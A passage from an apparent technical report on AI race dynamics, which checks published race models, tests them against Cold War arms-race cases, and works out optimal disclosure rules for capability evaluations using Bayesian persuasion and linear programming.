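Two formulas in the published papers contain slips. For small μ, Armstrong and colleagues give a formula for private risk that reduces to 1 − μ²/(3(η + 1)) with two laboratories. At μ = η = 1 this equals 5/6, but the integral gives 2/3. With five laboratories and μ = 3, their general formula gives a negative probability.

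The other slip affects the comparison between private and public results. Setting the two integrals against each other shows that, for μ of at least η + 1, publication is riskier when

μ > ((η + 1)² + η²)/3η

Emery-Xu and colleagues print (η + 1)³ where the correct term is (η + 1)². The cube makes publication look safer than private reporting in some cases where it is more dangerous. At η = 1, the cube puts the break-even point at μ = 3, but the risk there is 4/27 under private reporting and 8/27 under publication. At η = 1/2, the correct break-even point is μ = 1.67, not 2.42. Once enmity (η) exceeds about 0.62, publication is more dangerous for every μ of at least η + 1.

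### Why publication helps in some races and harms others

Take μ = 3 and η = 1 again and compare three pairs of laboratories.

| Capabilities | Risk with private results | Risk with public results |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 and 2.4 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| 1.5 and 0.2 | 0.25 | 0 |

In the first pair, each laboratory knows that it is strong and thinks its rival is probably weaker, so both take full precautions. After publication, they learn that they are almost level, and the leader's safety falls to 0.2. In the third pair, the stronger laboratory has only middling capability and cuts some safety in case its rival is close behind. After publication, it learns that the rival is far behind, and the danger disappears.

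Whether publication helps overall therefore depends on how common each type of race is. Private results lead to danger only when both laboratories are weak, because otherwise a strong laboratory wins, and strong laboratories are careful. At μ = 3 and η = 1, both fall below 2 with probability 4/9. Public results lead to danger whenever the gap is below 1, however strong the laboratories are, which happens with probability 5/9. As μ grows, the first probability shrinks with 1/μ² and the second only with 1/μ, so publication looks steadily worse than keeping results private.

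Low enmity can reverse this. At μ = 1 and η = 1/2, publication cuts the risk from 0.56 to 0.42, because a follower that doesn't much mind losing gives up at a smaller gap. Bova and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by having firms promise to give part of any enormous AI profits to good causes. If firms value those causes as highly as their own profits, promising half cuts enmity from 1 to 1/2. With μ = 1 and public results, this would cut the risk from 2/3 to 5/12.

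In every row of the first table, the safest rule is that nobody learns anything, because both laboratories are uncertain in the same way and can't tell whether cutting a corner would change the result. In the game at the start of the report, however, publishing the truth did better than silence when laboratories already thought a close race likely.

An institute can't really choose the rule that nobody learns, because a laboratory tests its own models and knows roughly how capable they are. Armstrong and colleagues defend the no-information case by arguing that teams in 2013 knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be, and so didn't know their ability to build it. That argument is hard to apply to today's leading laboratories. The race is also partly public now. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models this by letting rivals observe a firm's internal capabilities only after a deployment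 lag. In practice, an institute chooses whether to add public information to a race in which each laboratory already knows its own strength.

### What luck changes

When m is finite, the better performer can lose, and cutting safety buys less. The clearest case is two laboratories that know they are exactly level. Each wins half the time, and an extra unit of performance raises the chance of winning at the rate m/4. Balancing εηsm/4 against ε/2 gives

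s = min(1, 2/mη)

In the limit, s is zero, but with η = 1, s is 1/3 at m = 6 and 2/3 at m = 3. When m is 2 or less, rivals take full precautions even if they are level.

Luck also has a drawback, because it gives a follower a real chance of winning, and a follower takes fewer precautions than the leader. The next table gives the winner's expected safety under public results when η = 1.

| Gap | No luck | m = 6 | m = 3 |
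|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.88 |

Luck makes close races much safer and races with large gaps somewhat more dangerous. If μ is 1, small gaps are the most common, and the average risk falls from 0.67 with no luck to 0.57 at m = 6 and 0.28 at m = 3.

Emery-Xu and colleagues go further and argue that public results become safer than private ones when decisiveness, m, falls far enough. In their main example, with μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9, the switch happens at about m = 6. They reason that publicity creates contests between near-equals, where the return to extra performance is highest, so a fall in m quickly weakens the temptation to cut safety. With private results, the typical winner is already well ahead, so a fall in m changes little at first. Laboratories stay unsure where they stand and keep cutting safety, while weak and careless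 ones win more often.

The argument is plausible, but the paper's calculation for private results doesn't match the contest it defines. In the contest, luck affects *performance*, after both laboratories have chosen their safety. The formula instead adds luck to a laboratory's *capability* and then works out how careful such a laboratory would be. The two versions agree when there is no luck or when everybody is equally careful. They differ here because stronger laboratories are more careful, so performance differs less than capability does, and the same amount of luck matters more when it acts on performance.

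At m = 4, for example, the formula sets the safety of a laboratory in the middle of the range at 0.54. If its rival follows the formula, the laboratory does better by raising its safety to about 0.62, so the formula does not describe an equilibrium. Solving the stated contest numerically gives a risk of about 0.24 with private results, whereas the formula gives 0.36. The risk with public results is 0.31. At m = 2, the risk is about 0.01 with private results and 0.04 with public ones. In the paper's example, private results therefore remain safer at low decisiveness, and the crossing at m = 6 comes from the approximation.

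Luck still matters for policy. In this example, the risk from publishing everything falls from 0.495 in the limit to 0.31 at m = 4 and 0.04 at m = 2. When decisiveness is low, publishing adds little risk, and the benefits to defenders, buyers and legislators can outweigh it. Enmity, unlike decisiveness, can make publication the safer rule. In their plain summary of the work, Emery-Xu and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on any one model, including their own.

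An institute would also have to estimate decisiveness, which nobody can observe directly. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a new technology refines an existing one and low when researchers are still searching for an approach that works. They give the atomic bomb as an example of decisiveness rising. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the US could accurately forecast the remaining time to a bomb, and it then increased spending on the project, which reached 0.4 per cent of national income in 1944.

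*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) includes a similar parameter for uncertainty about the capability needed to build superintelligence. As that uncertainty disappears, the race becomes deterministic. But the paper gives governments only two choices, a complete pause or a race with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe.

### More laboratories, and losers that can cause harm

More competitors usually raise the risk. With n laboratories, the safety level when nobody learns is μ/(nη), up to a maximum of 1. At μ = 3 and η = 1, going from two laboratories to five raises the risk from 0 to 0.40 if nobody learns, from 0.15 to 0.50 with private results and from 0.30 to 0.54 with public ones. With private results, however, more competitors can lower the risk when capability matters a great deal. At μ = 10, it falls from about 0.013 with two laboratories to about 0.005 with five, because all five are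 unlikely to be weak at once.

The basic model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. In frontier AI the runners-up release models too. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore let the winner's safety count for a share γ of overall safety and the loser's for 1 − γ. With no information and no luck, each laboratory then chooses

s = min(1, μ[γ + (1 − γ)(1 − η)]/2η)

At μ = η = 1, lowering γ from 1 to 1/2 cuts safety from 1/2 to 1/4 and raises the risk from 1/2 to 3/4. Each laboratory bears the full loss of speed from its own care but controls only part of the result, so it takes less care. In the simulations, risk also rises under the other two rules as the loser's share grows. If losers matter this much, an institute that publishes only the leader's position ignores much of the danger.

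Other models differ on whether a large gap reduces risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite work by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe in which a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model of when states deploy risky technology, a follower facing a moderately hostile leader holds back unless it catches up. Neither result fits the rule that distant rivals always relax. The experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* also gives reason to watch laboratories that are behind.

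### Four Cold War cases

Emery-Xu and colleagues test their predictions on four historical races, one for each combination of a small or large gap and private or public information.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Private | South Africa's bomb: low risk | Missile race: high risk |
| Public | Space race: high risk | Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

The missile race is the best documented example. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated the number of their intercontinental missiles, hoping the US would think it was too far behind to compete. Instead, the US built more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. Emery-Xu and colleagues explain that the Soviets never proved their claims, so the US acted like a laboratory that privately believes it is weak.

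The missile gap doesn't quite match the paper's model. In the private regime, a laboratory knows its own capability and nothing specific about its rival's, whereas the US had an estimate of its rival that was wrong. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA history by Bird and Bird, describes the missile gap as a misperception and concludes that the real gap favoured the US. The model doesn't account for false claims. Most of the evidence also concerns how many missiles each side built, not what safety either gave up, although the paper separates races to build more weapons from races to build new ones.

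The period after the truth came out is a better test. The US intelligence agencies had once projected, in a joint *National Intelligence Estimate*, that the Soviets would have 140 to 200 missiles on launchers by mid-1961. Their new estimate in 1961, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, reduced the figure to between 10 and 25 launchers, though the Air Force's intelligence chief disagreed and put it at about 50. The model implies that the US should have relaxed once it knew it was far ahead, but it kept building.

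The Soviet Union kept building too, and had between 105 and 120 operational launchers by October 1963, according to a later US intelligence estimate. That buildup may partly reflect earlier decisions, since the Soviets had begun all 18 of their known launch complexes before December 1961. But a March 1963 assessment by US agencies, *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63*, concluded that the Soviets were unwilling to accept inferiority, even though they were not trying to match American numbers. The Soviet Union, the follower in this case, looked for other ways to compete.

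Sputnik fits the prediction for close rivals better. Before the Soviet Union launched the satellite in October 1957, the US had underestimated Soviet progress and given its own programme low priority. President Eisenhower then pushed the American programme forward. A test launch failed that December, and an American satellite reached orbit in January 1958. The failure may be a sign of haste, but it is weak evidence of a race to the bottom on safety. The authors accept that the space race probably carried a lower overall risk than other technology races.

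Sputnik and the missile race are also not independent cases. The Soviet Union tested its first successful intercontinental missile in August 1957, two months before Sputnik. Bird and Bird say the two successes set off a single American reaction, which included new or faster funding for about a dozen strategic weapons programmes. The table splits that reaction between two categories, private information with a large gap and public information with a small gap.

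South Africa developed nuclear weapons in secret from 1971, assembling its first in 1979 and five more by 1990. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that secrecy prevented a race because rivals did not know how far behind they were. The paper calls the first weapon thermonuclear, but South Africa's bombs were simpler fission devices. The close rival is also unclear, since both superpowers were far ahead and the paper names no neighbour that would have raced if it had known. The case does show that secrecy can spare a country sanctions and pressure, but that is different from making a close competitor more careful.

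The Non-Proliferation Treaty is supposed to be a case of followers giving up because everybody can see the gap. Argentina and Brazil had the technical ability to build nuclear weapons but didn't. But the treaty also offers access to peaceful nuclear technology, and states that pursue weapons risk international retaliation. These incentives change the payoffs, so they could explain the restraint even if beliefs about the gap hadn't changed. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute North Korea's decision to build weapons to high enmity. Without a separate measure of enmity, this explanation could account for any state that raced.

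The paper's atomic bomb example also contains evidence against its argument. The paper suggests that uncertainty about German progress pushed the US to put development ahead of safety, and it quotes Einstein's later regret that he had not known Germany would fail. But it also notes Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose. A programme that has gathered money and staff may not slow down just because its rival turns out to be far behind, and the model leaves out this momentum.

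Random guesses of "high" or "low" for four unrelated cases would all be right one time in 16. The match here is weaker evidence than those odds suggest, because the cases were chosen after their outcomes were known and two of them share a cause. The four cases show that leaders respond to what they believe about a rival's progress, sometimes dramatically, but not how often publication calms a race or by how much. A stronger test would select races before looking at their outcomes and measure what each side believed about the gap, how much it disliked losing and which precautions it dropped.

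## Work out the best message for one laboratory

An institute can usually do better than publishing everything or nothing. The best rule is easiest to find when only one laboratory reacts to the message, so suppose the leader has already settled its plans and a single follower is deciding whether to race. Kamenica and Gentzkow solved this kind of problem, in which one sender commits to a disclosure rule and one receiver reads the message and acts on it.

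### The follower's decision

If the gap is close, the follower gains 3 by racing, because it may overtake the leader. If the gap is far, it loses 2, because it spends money and takes risks in a contest that it will almost certainly lose. Staying careful brings 0 either way. If the follower believes with probability b that the gap is close, racing brings an average of

3b − 2(1 − b) = 5b − 2

This is positive when b is above 0.4, so the follower races above that threshold and otherwise stays careful. For any gain G and loss L, the threshold is q = L/(G + L).

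Suppose the follower's prior that the gap is close is 0.6, after taking into account its own tests and public ones. If the institute says nothing, the follower always races. If the institute always publishes the truth, the follower races only when the gap is close, which is 60 per cent of the time.

The example assumes that a follower gives up when it is far behind. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* notes that the economists Harris and Vickers studied this effect in the 1980s, in models where firms observe and respond to their rivals' progress. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* found that players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. This seems to conflict with the assumption, but the finding applies more to followers within reach of the leader than to those far behind. An unsafe move gained only half a step on a safe one, and nobody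 knew which round would be the last, so a player who was behind could often still hope to catch up.

### Spread the follower's beliefs

The follower's posteriors must average 0.6 under any rule the institute announces. The institute can only choose how to spread them, and it wants to put as much probability as possible on posteriors of 0.4 or less.

Every posterior below 0.6 needs another above 0.6 to balance it. The highest possible posterior is 1, so certainty that the race is close balances the most. On the low side, the institute should go no further than it must, which means stopping at exactly 0.4. If R is the probability that the follower ends up certain and races, then

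R × 1 + (1 − R) × 0.4 = 0.6

which gives R = 1/3. For any prior p above the threshold q, the same calculation gives

R = (p − q)/(1 − q)

No rule can do better. Under any rule, the follower's average belief is at most 1 when it races and at most q when it stays careful. The overall average p therefore can't exceed R + (1 − R)q, so R is at least (p − q)/(1 − q).

To turn these beliefs into a disclosure rule, the institute calculates the probability of sending each message in each state. It multiplies the state's posterior probability after the message by the message's overall probability, then divides by the state's prior probability. We can call the message that leaves the follower's belief at 0.4 "no clear contest". Its overall probability is 2/3.

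In a close case: (0.4 × 2/3) / 0.6 = 4/9

In a far case: (0.6 × 2/3) / 0.4 = 1

The institute reports "no clear contest" in every far case and in four out of nine close ones. In the rest, it reports "close contest". In 90 tests, the gap would be close about 54 times and far about 36 times. The institute would report "no clear contest" 60 times, 24 of them in close cases, so a follower who reads that message knows that the chance of a close race is 24/60, or 0.4. The follower stays careful those 60 times and races the other 30.

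*Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2021) describes another way to find the same rule, which is to treat the problem as packing a knapsack. This also works when there are many states. The institute puts every far case into the reassuring message. Those cases have a total probability of 0.4, and the follower would lose 2 by racing in each, so the knapsack's capacity is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. Close cases use up 3 per unit of probability. The institute can therefore add close cases with a total probability of 0.8/3 = 0.267, or 4/9 of the 0.6 total for close cases, before the follower starts to prefer racing.

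### What the follower gets out of it

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that two features of this rule hold much more generally. First, when the follower does what the institute least wants, the follower is certain of the state. If "close contest" included any far cases, the institute could move them to "no clear contest", where they would make the follower more willing to stay careful. Second, when the follower stays careful, it is indifferent between staying careful and not. If it strictly preferred care, the institute could put a few more close cases into "no clear contest" and the follower would still stay careful.

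As a result, the report leaves the follower no better or worse off than silence. Under silence, the follower races every time and averages 5 × 0.6 − 2 = 1. Under the best rule, it races a third of the time and gets 3 each time, which also averages 1. If it knew the full truth, it would average 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, so it could still gain up to 0.8 by finding out the rest for itself.

The exact indifference also makes the rule fragile. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that an indifferent receiver does what the sender prefers, and an institute shouldn't rely on that. It could aim for a posterior of 0.35 instead, sending "no clear contest" in about 36 per cent of close cases rather than 44 per cent. The follower would then race 38 per cent of the time instead of 33, but the margin is probably worth the extra five percentage points.

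### Draw the payoff curve

The method is easier to remember as a graph. The horizontal axis shows the follower's belief that the race is close, from 0 to 1, and the vertical axis shows the probability that the follower stays careful. The institute's payoff curve is flat at 1 until the belief reaches 0.4, where it drops to 0, and it stays at 0 for all higher beliefs.

The next step is to draw a straight line from the edge of the cliff, at belief 0.4 and height 1, to the bottom right corner, at belief 1 and height 0. The flat top and this line form the *concave envelope*, the lowest curve that never dips below the payoff curve and never bends upwards. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the envelope's height at the prior is the best result any disclosure rule can achieve.

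At a prior of 0.6 the envelope is 2/3 high, so the follower stays careful two-thirds of the time. The institute should create the two posteriors at the ends of the sloping line, 0.4 and 1. The prior is a third of the way from 0.4 to 1, so the follower should end up certain, with a posterior of 1, a third of the time. If the institute stays silent, its payoff is the height of the payoff curve itself, which is 0 at this prior. If it discloses everything, its payoff is the height of a straight line from the top left corner to the bottom right one, which is 0.4 at this prior.

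The prosecutor's curve from the start of the report is a similar step in the other direction. It stays at 0 until the judge's belief in guilt reaches 0.5, where it jumps to 1, so the envelope rises in a straight line from the origin to that corner. At the prior of 0.3, the envelope is 0.6, which is the 60 per cent conviction rate.

### When silence is best

If the follower's prior is 0.4 or lower, the envelope and the payoff curve are both at 1. The follower already does what the institute wants, so publication can make it race more but not less. The prosecutor is in the same position when the judge would convict anyway. The textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) notes that the prosecutor gains from persuasion only if the prior is below 0.5.

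With a prior of 0.3, publishing the truth would make the follower race 30 per cent of the time. A badly drawn category could raise that to nearly 75 per cent. Suppose that the institute unintentionally copies the prosecutor's method and reports "possible close contest" in every close case and in slightly fewer than 9 out of 14 far ones. The follower's belief after that message is just above 0.4, so it races whenever it receives the message.

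Some publications are harmless at this prior. A report that moves the follower's belief to 0.2 half of the time and to 0.4 the other half never makes the follower race, and it gives other readers useful information.

The table shows how often the follower races at different priors, with the threshold fixed at 0.4.

| Prior probability of "close" | Silence | Full disclosure | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
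| 0.3 | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 50% | 17% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 60% | 33% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 80% | 67% |
| 0.95 | 100% | 95% | 92% |

A vague message helps most when the follower is only slightly inclined to race. When the prior probability of a close case is 0.5, a vague message prevents racing in 33 more cases out of 100 than full disclosure does. At 0.95 it prevents only about 3 more, because there are few far cases to mix with the close ones. An institute that doesn't know the prior can design its rule for the least favourable plausible one. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) supports this approach for problems with two states.

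The threshold matters as much as the prior. If the follower lost 3 instead of 2 by racing against a distant leader, the threshold would rise to 0.5 and racing under the best rule would fall from 33 to 20 per cent. If the loss were 4.5, the threshold would reach 0.6 and the follower would stay careful without any message.

### When the follower can cut safety a little

A laboratory can also trim its safety work without abandoning it. The formula for R no longer applies in this case, but the envelope still does. Suppose that trimming gains 1.5 if the gap is close and loses 1 if it is far, while racing gains 3 or loses 4.5. The follower then stays careful while it puts the probability of a close gap below 0.4, trims between 0.4 and 0.7, and races above 0.7. Suppose also that trimming does 0.4 times as much harm as racing.

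The payoff is now 1 up to a posterior of 0.4, 0.6 from there to 0.7, and 0 after that. At 0.7, the earlier sloping line has a height of 0.5, which is below the payoff of 0.6, so the envelope has to bend there. At a prior of 0.6, the best rule therefore produces a posterior of 0.4 a third of the time and 0.7 two-thirds of the time.

| Rule | Average harm (an all-out race = 1) |
|---|---|
| Full disclosure | 0.60 |
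| Silence | 0.40 |
| "Close contest" or "no clear contest", as before | 0.33 |
| Posteriors of 0.4 and 0.7 | 0.27 |

The institute sends the more reassuring message in half of the far cases and two-ninths of the close ones, and the more worrying message in the rest. It never announces that the race is close. Full disclosure is now worse than silence, because most of the time it makes a follower race all out when it would otherwise have trimmed. If trimming did more than half as much harm as racing, the corner would fall below the sloping line and the original rule would be best again.

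### Write the rule as a reporting category

An institute can present the two-message rule as a set of deliberately coarse categories. Before testing, it announces that it will report either "close contest" or "no clear contest" and says which results belong under each heading. Coarse reporting is common. Kamenica and Gentzkow mention schools that choose broad grades and agencies that score hospitals, and Zeng's *Derandomization of Persuasion Mechanisms* adds bond ratings and bank stress tests. Banks that pass a stress test all get the same label, while those that fail may have their results revealed. The follower's rule similarly groups the reassuring cases together and identifies the worrying ones.

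Four in ten of the cases that the institute labels "no clear contest" are close, so a label such as "wide gap" would be false for them. The published rule has to define what the label covers, including some close races.

The institute must also avoid publishing anything else that lets the follower tell close cases from far ones, such as the leader's score or the cost of a successful run. The calculation works only if the category is the follower's only new information about the gap.

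### Replace the coin toss with a threshold

As it stands, the rule requires the institute to choose at random which close races to report. A public body would find this hard to defend, because it might treat two identical results differently and outsiders couldn't easily check that the choice was random. In *Commitment and Randomization in Communication*, Kamenica and Lin (2024) call a school's grading policy fair only if it gives the same grade to students with the same relevant attributes, and random grading fails that test.

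With only two states, the institute would do much worse if it could not randomise its message. Kamenica and Lin calculate that a prosecutor who had to treat identical cases alike would reveal everything and win 30 per cent of his cases instead of 60. The institute would likewise have to choose between silence and the full truth, and the follower would race 60 per cent of the time instead of 33.

Real gaps take many values, however, so a fixed cut-off can replace the coin toss. Suppose that the gap is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 50 points and that "close" means less than 30, so the prior is still 0.6. If the follower's payoffs are the same as before, the institute can report "close contest" when the gap is below 16.7 points and "no clear contest" otherwise. The second message then covers close gaps from 16.7 to 30 points, a range of 13.3, and far gaps from 30 to 50, a range of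 20. On hearing it, the follower's belief that the gap is close is 13.3/33.3, or 0.4, the same as with the coin toss, because the follower can't see where in the range the gap lies.

The follower's gain from racing probably shrinks gradually as the gap widens, which makes a threshold work even better. Suppose the gain is 3 when the two laboratories are level and falls by 0.1 for each point of the gap. Racing then breaks even at 30 points and loses 2 at 50. With no disclosure, the follower expects an average gap of 25 points, where racing gains 0.5, so it always races. If it learns the exact gap, it races whenever the gap is below 30 points, which is 60 per cent of the time.

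The institute now needs a cut-off t such that the gaps above it average 30, where the follower is indifferent:

(t + 50)/2 = 30, so t = 10

The institute reports "close contest" only when the gap is below 10 points, and the follower races only 20 per cent of the time. This is better than one-third because the follower has less incentive to race when the gap is between 10 and 30 than in a dead heat, so the institute can group more of these cases with the same number of wide-gap cases.

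Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, prove that there is always a best rule that uses no randomness when the state varies continuously, no single value of it has positive probability, and the receiver chooses among a finite number of actions. Zeng proves a similar result for several receivers with private information, under extra conditions on their payoffs. Test scores aren't perfectly continuous, but the loss from rounding is small. With two possible actions, Titova and Zhang show that this loss is less than the prior probability of the result at the cut-off. If the gap comes in 50 equally likely whole points, the loss is less than 2 percentage points. In the example with fixed payoffs, the follower would race 34 per cent of the time instead of 33.3.

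A threshold also makes the rule easier to keep. Titova and Zhang find that when the state is continuous and the receiver has two actions, a sender who can make only true statements does as well as one bound by an announced rule. An institute still has to convince laboratories that its statements are true.

### Choose which races to leave in the open

The cut-off at 10 points minimises the number of races but leaves the closest ones. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, those are also the most dangerous, because the leader's safety falls as the gap narrows. An institute that cares about accidents may therefore prefer more races if they are safer.

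The institute could instead put gaps below 7.6 points into "no clear contest" together with those above 30, and openly report the ones in between. The follower would again be indifferent when it read "no clear contest", but would race 45 per cent of the time rather than 20.

Whether this is an improvement depends on how quickly the harm from a race falls as the gap grows. Suppose the harm falls from 1 when there is no gap to 0 when the gap is 30 points. If it falls in a straight line, the two rules do the same harm on average, 0.167. If it falls faster at first, in proportion to the square of the remaining distance to 30, the average harm is 0.141 under the cut-off at 10 and 0.083 under the alternative. If it falls more slowly at first than a straight line, the cut-off is better.

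Nobody has measured this for frontier AI. A category that contains both near-ties and very large leads would also be useless to most other readers and hard to explain to a legislature. The simple cut-off is probably the better choice unless an institute has good evidence that near-ties are far more dangerous than other close races.

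## Extend the calculation to several competing laboratories

In the previous section, only the follower reacted to the institute's message. Usually both laboratories react, and each has to guess what the other will do, which depends on what the institute told the other.

The earlier game with a threshold of 0.6 avoided this problem, because racing paid above that threshold whatever the rival did. Suppose instead that two identical laboratories face these gains and losses from racing, compared with staying careful:

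| | Rival stays careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Close | +2 | +4 |
| Far | −4 | −2 |

A rival that races makes racing more attractive by 2 in either state, perhaps because a careful laboratory would then almost certainly lose. If a laboratory puts the probability of "close" at p and the probability that its rival races at r, racing brings an average of

2p − 4(1 − p) + 2r = 6p + 2r − 4

A laboratory does better by racing when p is above 2/3 if its rival is careful, and when p is above 1/3 if its rival is certain to race. Between those values, it does best by copying what it expects its rival to do. For example, if p is 0.5, it races if it thinks the rival is more likely than not to race. A private message that calms one laboratory may therefore have no effect if that laboratory suspects that its rival received an alarming one.

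The rival reasons in the same way, so each laboratory's beliefs about the other's beliefs matter too. In *On Information Design in Games*, Mathevet, Perego and Taneva work out how far a designer can manipulate these layers of belief, and they extend the concave envelope to many players. Working directly with the actions that follow from the beliefs is usually easier.

### Recommendations that laboratories want to follow

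In this model, the institute sends each laboratory one word, "careful" or "race". "Race" stands for any message that leads a laboratory to race, such as "close contest", since no public body would recommend racing outright. The institute fixes in advance how often it will send each combination of words in each state. A *Bayes correlated equilibrium* is a pattern of recommendations, across all the states, that every laboratory wants to follow given what it can infer from its own recommendation.

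To write this down, let ψ(θ) be the prior probability of state θ, and let σ(a | θ) be the probability that the institute recommends the combination of actions a in that state. Laboratory i's payoff is uᵢ. The pattern is a Bayes correlated equilibrium if, for every laboratory i, every action aᵢ that the institute might recommend to it and every alternative aᵢ′,

Σ ψ(θ) σ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ | θ) [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, θ) − uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ, θ)] ≥ 0

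The sum runs over all states θ and all combinations a₋ᵢ of the other laboratories' actions. These inequalities, called the obedience constraints, each compare following a given recommendation with taking one alternative action, counting only the cases in which the laboratory receives that recommendation. The laboratory sees its own recommendation but not the others', so it averages over what the other laboratories might have been told.

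*Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games* (Bergemann and Morris, 2016) proves that these patterns are exactly the ones that can arise in a Bayesian Nash equilibrium under some disclosure rule. Oyama's lecture notes, *Bayes Correlated Equilibrium* (2023), give a short proof of both directions.

First, any equilibrium under any disclosure rule can be reproduced by sending only recommendations. Suppose that a laboratory races after reading either "level" or "slightly behind". Racing is its best choice after each message, so it remains the best choice if the laboratory learns only that it would have read one of the two. The institute can therefore merge both messages into "race" without changing anybody's behaviour. Second, if a pattern satisfies the obedience constraints, the institute can send the recommendations themselves, and following them is an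 equilibrium.

The theorem guarantees that the laboratories can settle on the pattern, but they may settle on another equilibrium. Whitmeyer (2026), in *What it is to Obey*, shows that a designer can always limit herself to obeyed recommendations only if she assumes that the players will choose the equilibrium she prefers.

### Write the choice as a linear programme

The obedience constraints and the average amount of racing are both linear in the probabilities σ that the institute chooses. The best rule therefore solves a linear programme, a standard problem in which a computer maximises a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums. The institute picks the pattern it likes best from those the laboratories would follow.

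Let the prior probability of "close" be 0.8 in the two-laboratory game. If the institute says nothing, a laboratory that expects its rival to stay careful has an expected gain from racing of 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. The expected gain is 2.8 if it expects its rival to race, so both laboratories always race. If the institute publishes the truth, both race only when the state is "close", which is 80 per cent of the time.

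The laboratories are identical, so the programme needs only four unknowns. Let x be the probability that the gap is close and both laboratories hear "careful", and let y be the probability that the gap is close and laboratory 1 alone hears it. By symmetry, laboratory 2 is the only one to hear it with the same probability. Let z and w be the corresponding probabilities when the gap is far. The institute then solves

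maximise x + y + z + w

subject to

2x + 4y ≤ 4z + 2w

x + 2y ≤ 0.8

z + 2w ≤ 0.2

with no unknown below zero. The first line is the probability that a given laboratory stays careful. The second is the obedience constraint for "careful". Its left side is what a laboratory gives up by staying careful when the gap is close, and its right side is what it saves by staying careful when the gap is far. The other two lines keep the totals within the prior. The constraint for "race" takes care of itself, because racing is worthwhile on average and the cases where it isn't are already under "careful".

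The solution is x = 0.4 and z = 0.2, with y and w at zero. Both laboratories hear "careful" in every far case and in half of the close ones, and the obedience constraint holds with nothing to spare:

0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 0.5 × 2

Both sides equal 0.8. In 100 tests, both laboratories would hear "careful" 60 times, 40 of them in close cases. A laboratory that hears "careful" therefore puts the probability of "close" at 2/3, which is the threshold against a careful rival. The laboratories would race in the other 40 tests.

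| Rule | How often each laboratory races |
|---|---|
| Silence | 100% |
| Full disclosure | 80% |
| Best rule | 40% |

No rule does better. A laboratory can gain at most 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 from far cases. It loses at least 2 in every close case where it stays careful, so the total probability of those cases can't exceed 0.4.

Oyama also writes out the dual programme, which assigns a value to each constraint. The value for the obedience constraint here is 1/2, so each extra unit a laboratory expects to lose by racing in far cases adds half a unit of care. If a laboratory lost 5 instead of 4 by racing against a distant rival, the right side of the constraint would rise from 0.8 to 1.0 and racing would fall from 40 to 30 per cent.

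The frequency of racing also cannot fall below 40 per cent under any other source of information, because the theorem covers everything the laboratories could learn, whether from the institute, a leak or a rival's product launch. Economists often use the theorem to make predictions without knowing what the players know. *Inference on Auctions with Weak Assumptions on Information* (2017) applies it to bidders whose private information the researcher cannot see. Doval and Eilat (2023), in *The Core of Bayesian Persuasion*, consider an observer who sees how often a single player takes each action, but not in which state, and work out which frequencies could result from some information. In the previous section's example with a prior of 0.6, an observer who saw the follower race clearly less than a third of the time could conclude that the assumed prior or payoffs were wrong.

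### More laboratories and unequal ones

The same rule works for more than two laboratories if the gain from racing depends on the share of rivals that race. When all the laboratories hear the same word, a laboratory that hears "careful" expects all its rivals to be careful, so it faces the same constraint as before and racing stays at 40 per cent.

The general programme grows quickly with the number of laboratories because it needs an unknown for every combination of actions in every state. Ten laboratories with two actions and two states need 2 × 2¹⁰ = 2,048 unknowns, which a computer can handle easily, but the programme for fifty would be too large to solve without a shortcut. *Algorithmic Information Design in Multi-Player Games* (2021) provides a shortcut for a class of congestion games, where players choose among a few shared resources, by tracking summary probabilities instead of every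 combination. If the laboratories are identical, the institute needs to track only how many of them race, which cuts the 2,048 unknowns to 22. The size of the programme is unlikely to be the main obstacle in frontier AI.

Unequal laboratories cause more trouble. Suppose that laboratory 2 has more money to burn and loses only 2 when it races against a careful rival in a far case. If both laboratories hear the same word, the institute has to satisfy laboratory 2, which can now stay careful in only a quarter of close cases. Both then race 60 per cent of the time. The institute does better if it sometimes sends "careful" to laboratory 1 alone. Laboratory 1's constraint allows this in close cases with a probability of 0.1:

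0.2 × 4 = 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 4

Its racing falls to 50 per cent, while laboratory 2 still races 60 per cent of the time.

### Account for what laboratories already know

So far we have assumed that the laboratories know nothing before the institute's announcement. In reality, each knows its own capability and can compare it with public information about the field. Suppose this gives each laboratory a private hint, "close" or "far", which is right with probability q, and that the two hints are independent given the true state. The institute has tested both models, so assume for now that it knows each laboratory's hint.

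Game theorists call a laboratory with a particular piece of private information a *type*. Each type has its own obedience constraints, since a laboratory that already suspects a close race needs more reassurance than one that doesn't. If the hints are right 80 per cent of the time, an alarmed laboratory starts out 94 per cent sure that the race is close. The institute has few far cases with which to calm it, because such a laboratory is wrong only 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 of the time. Its constraint is

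0.04 × 4 = 0.08 × 2

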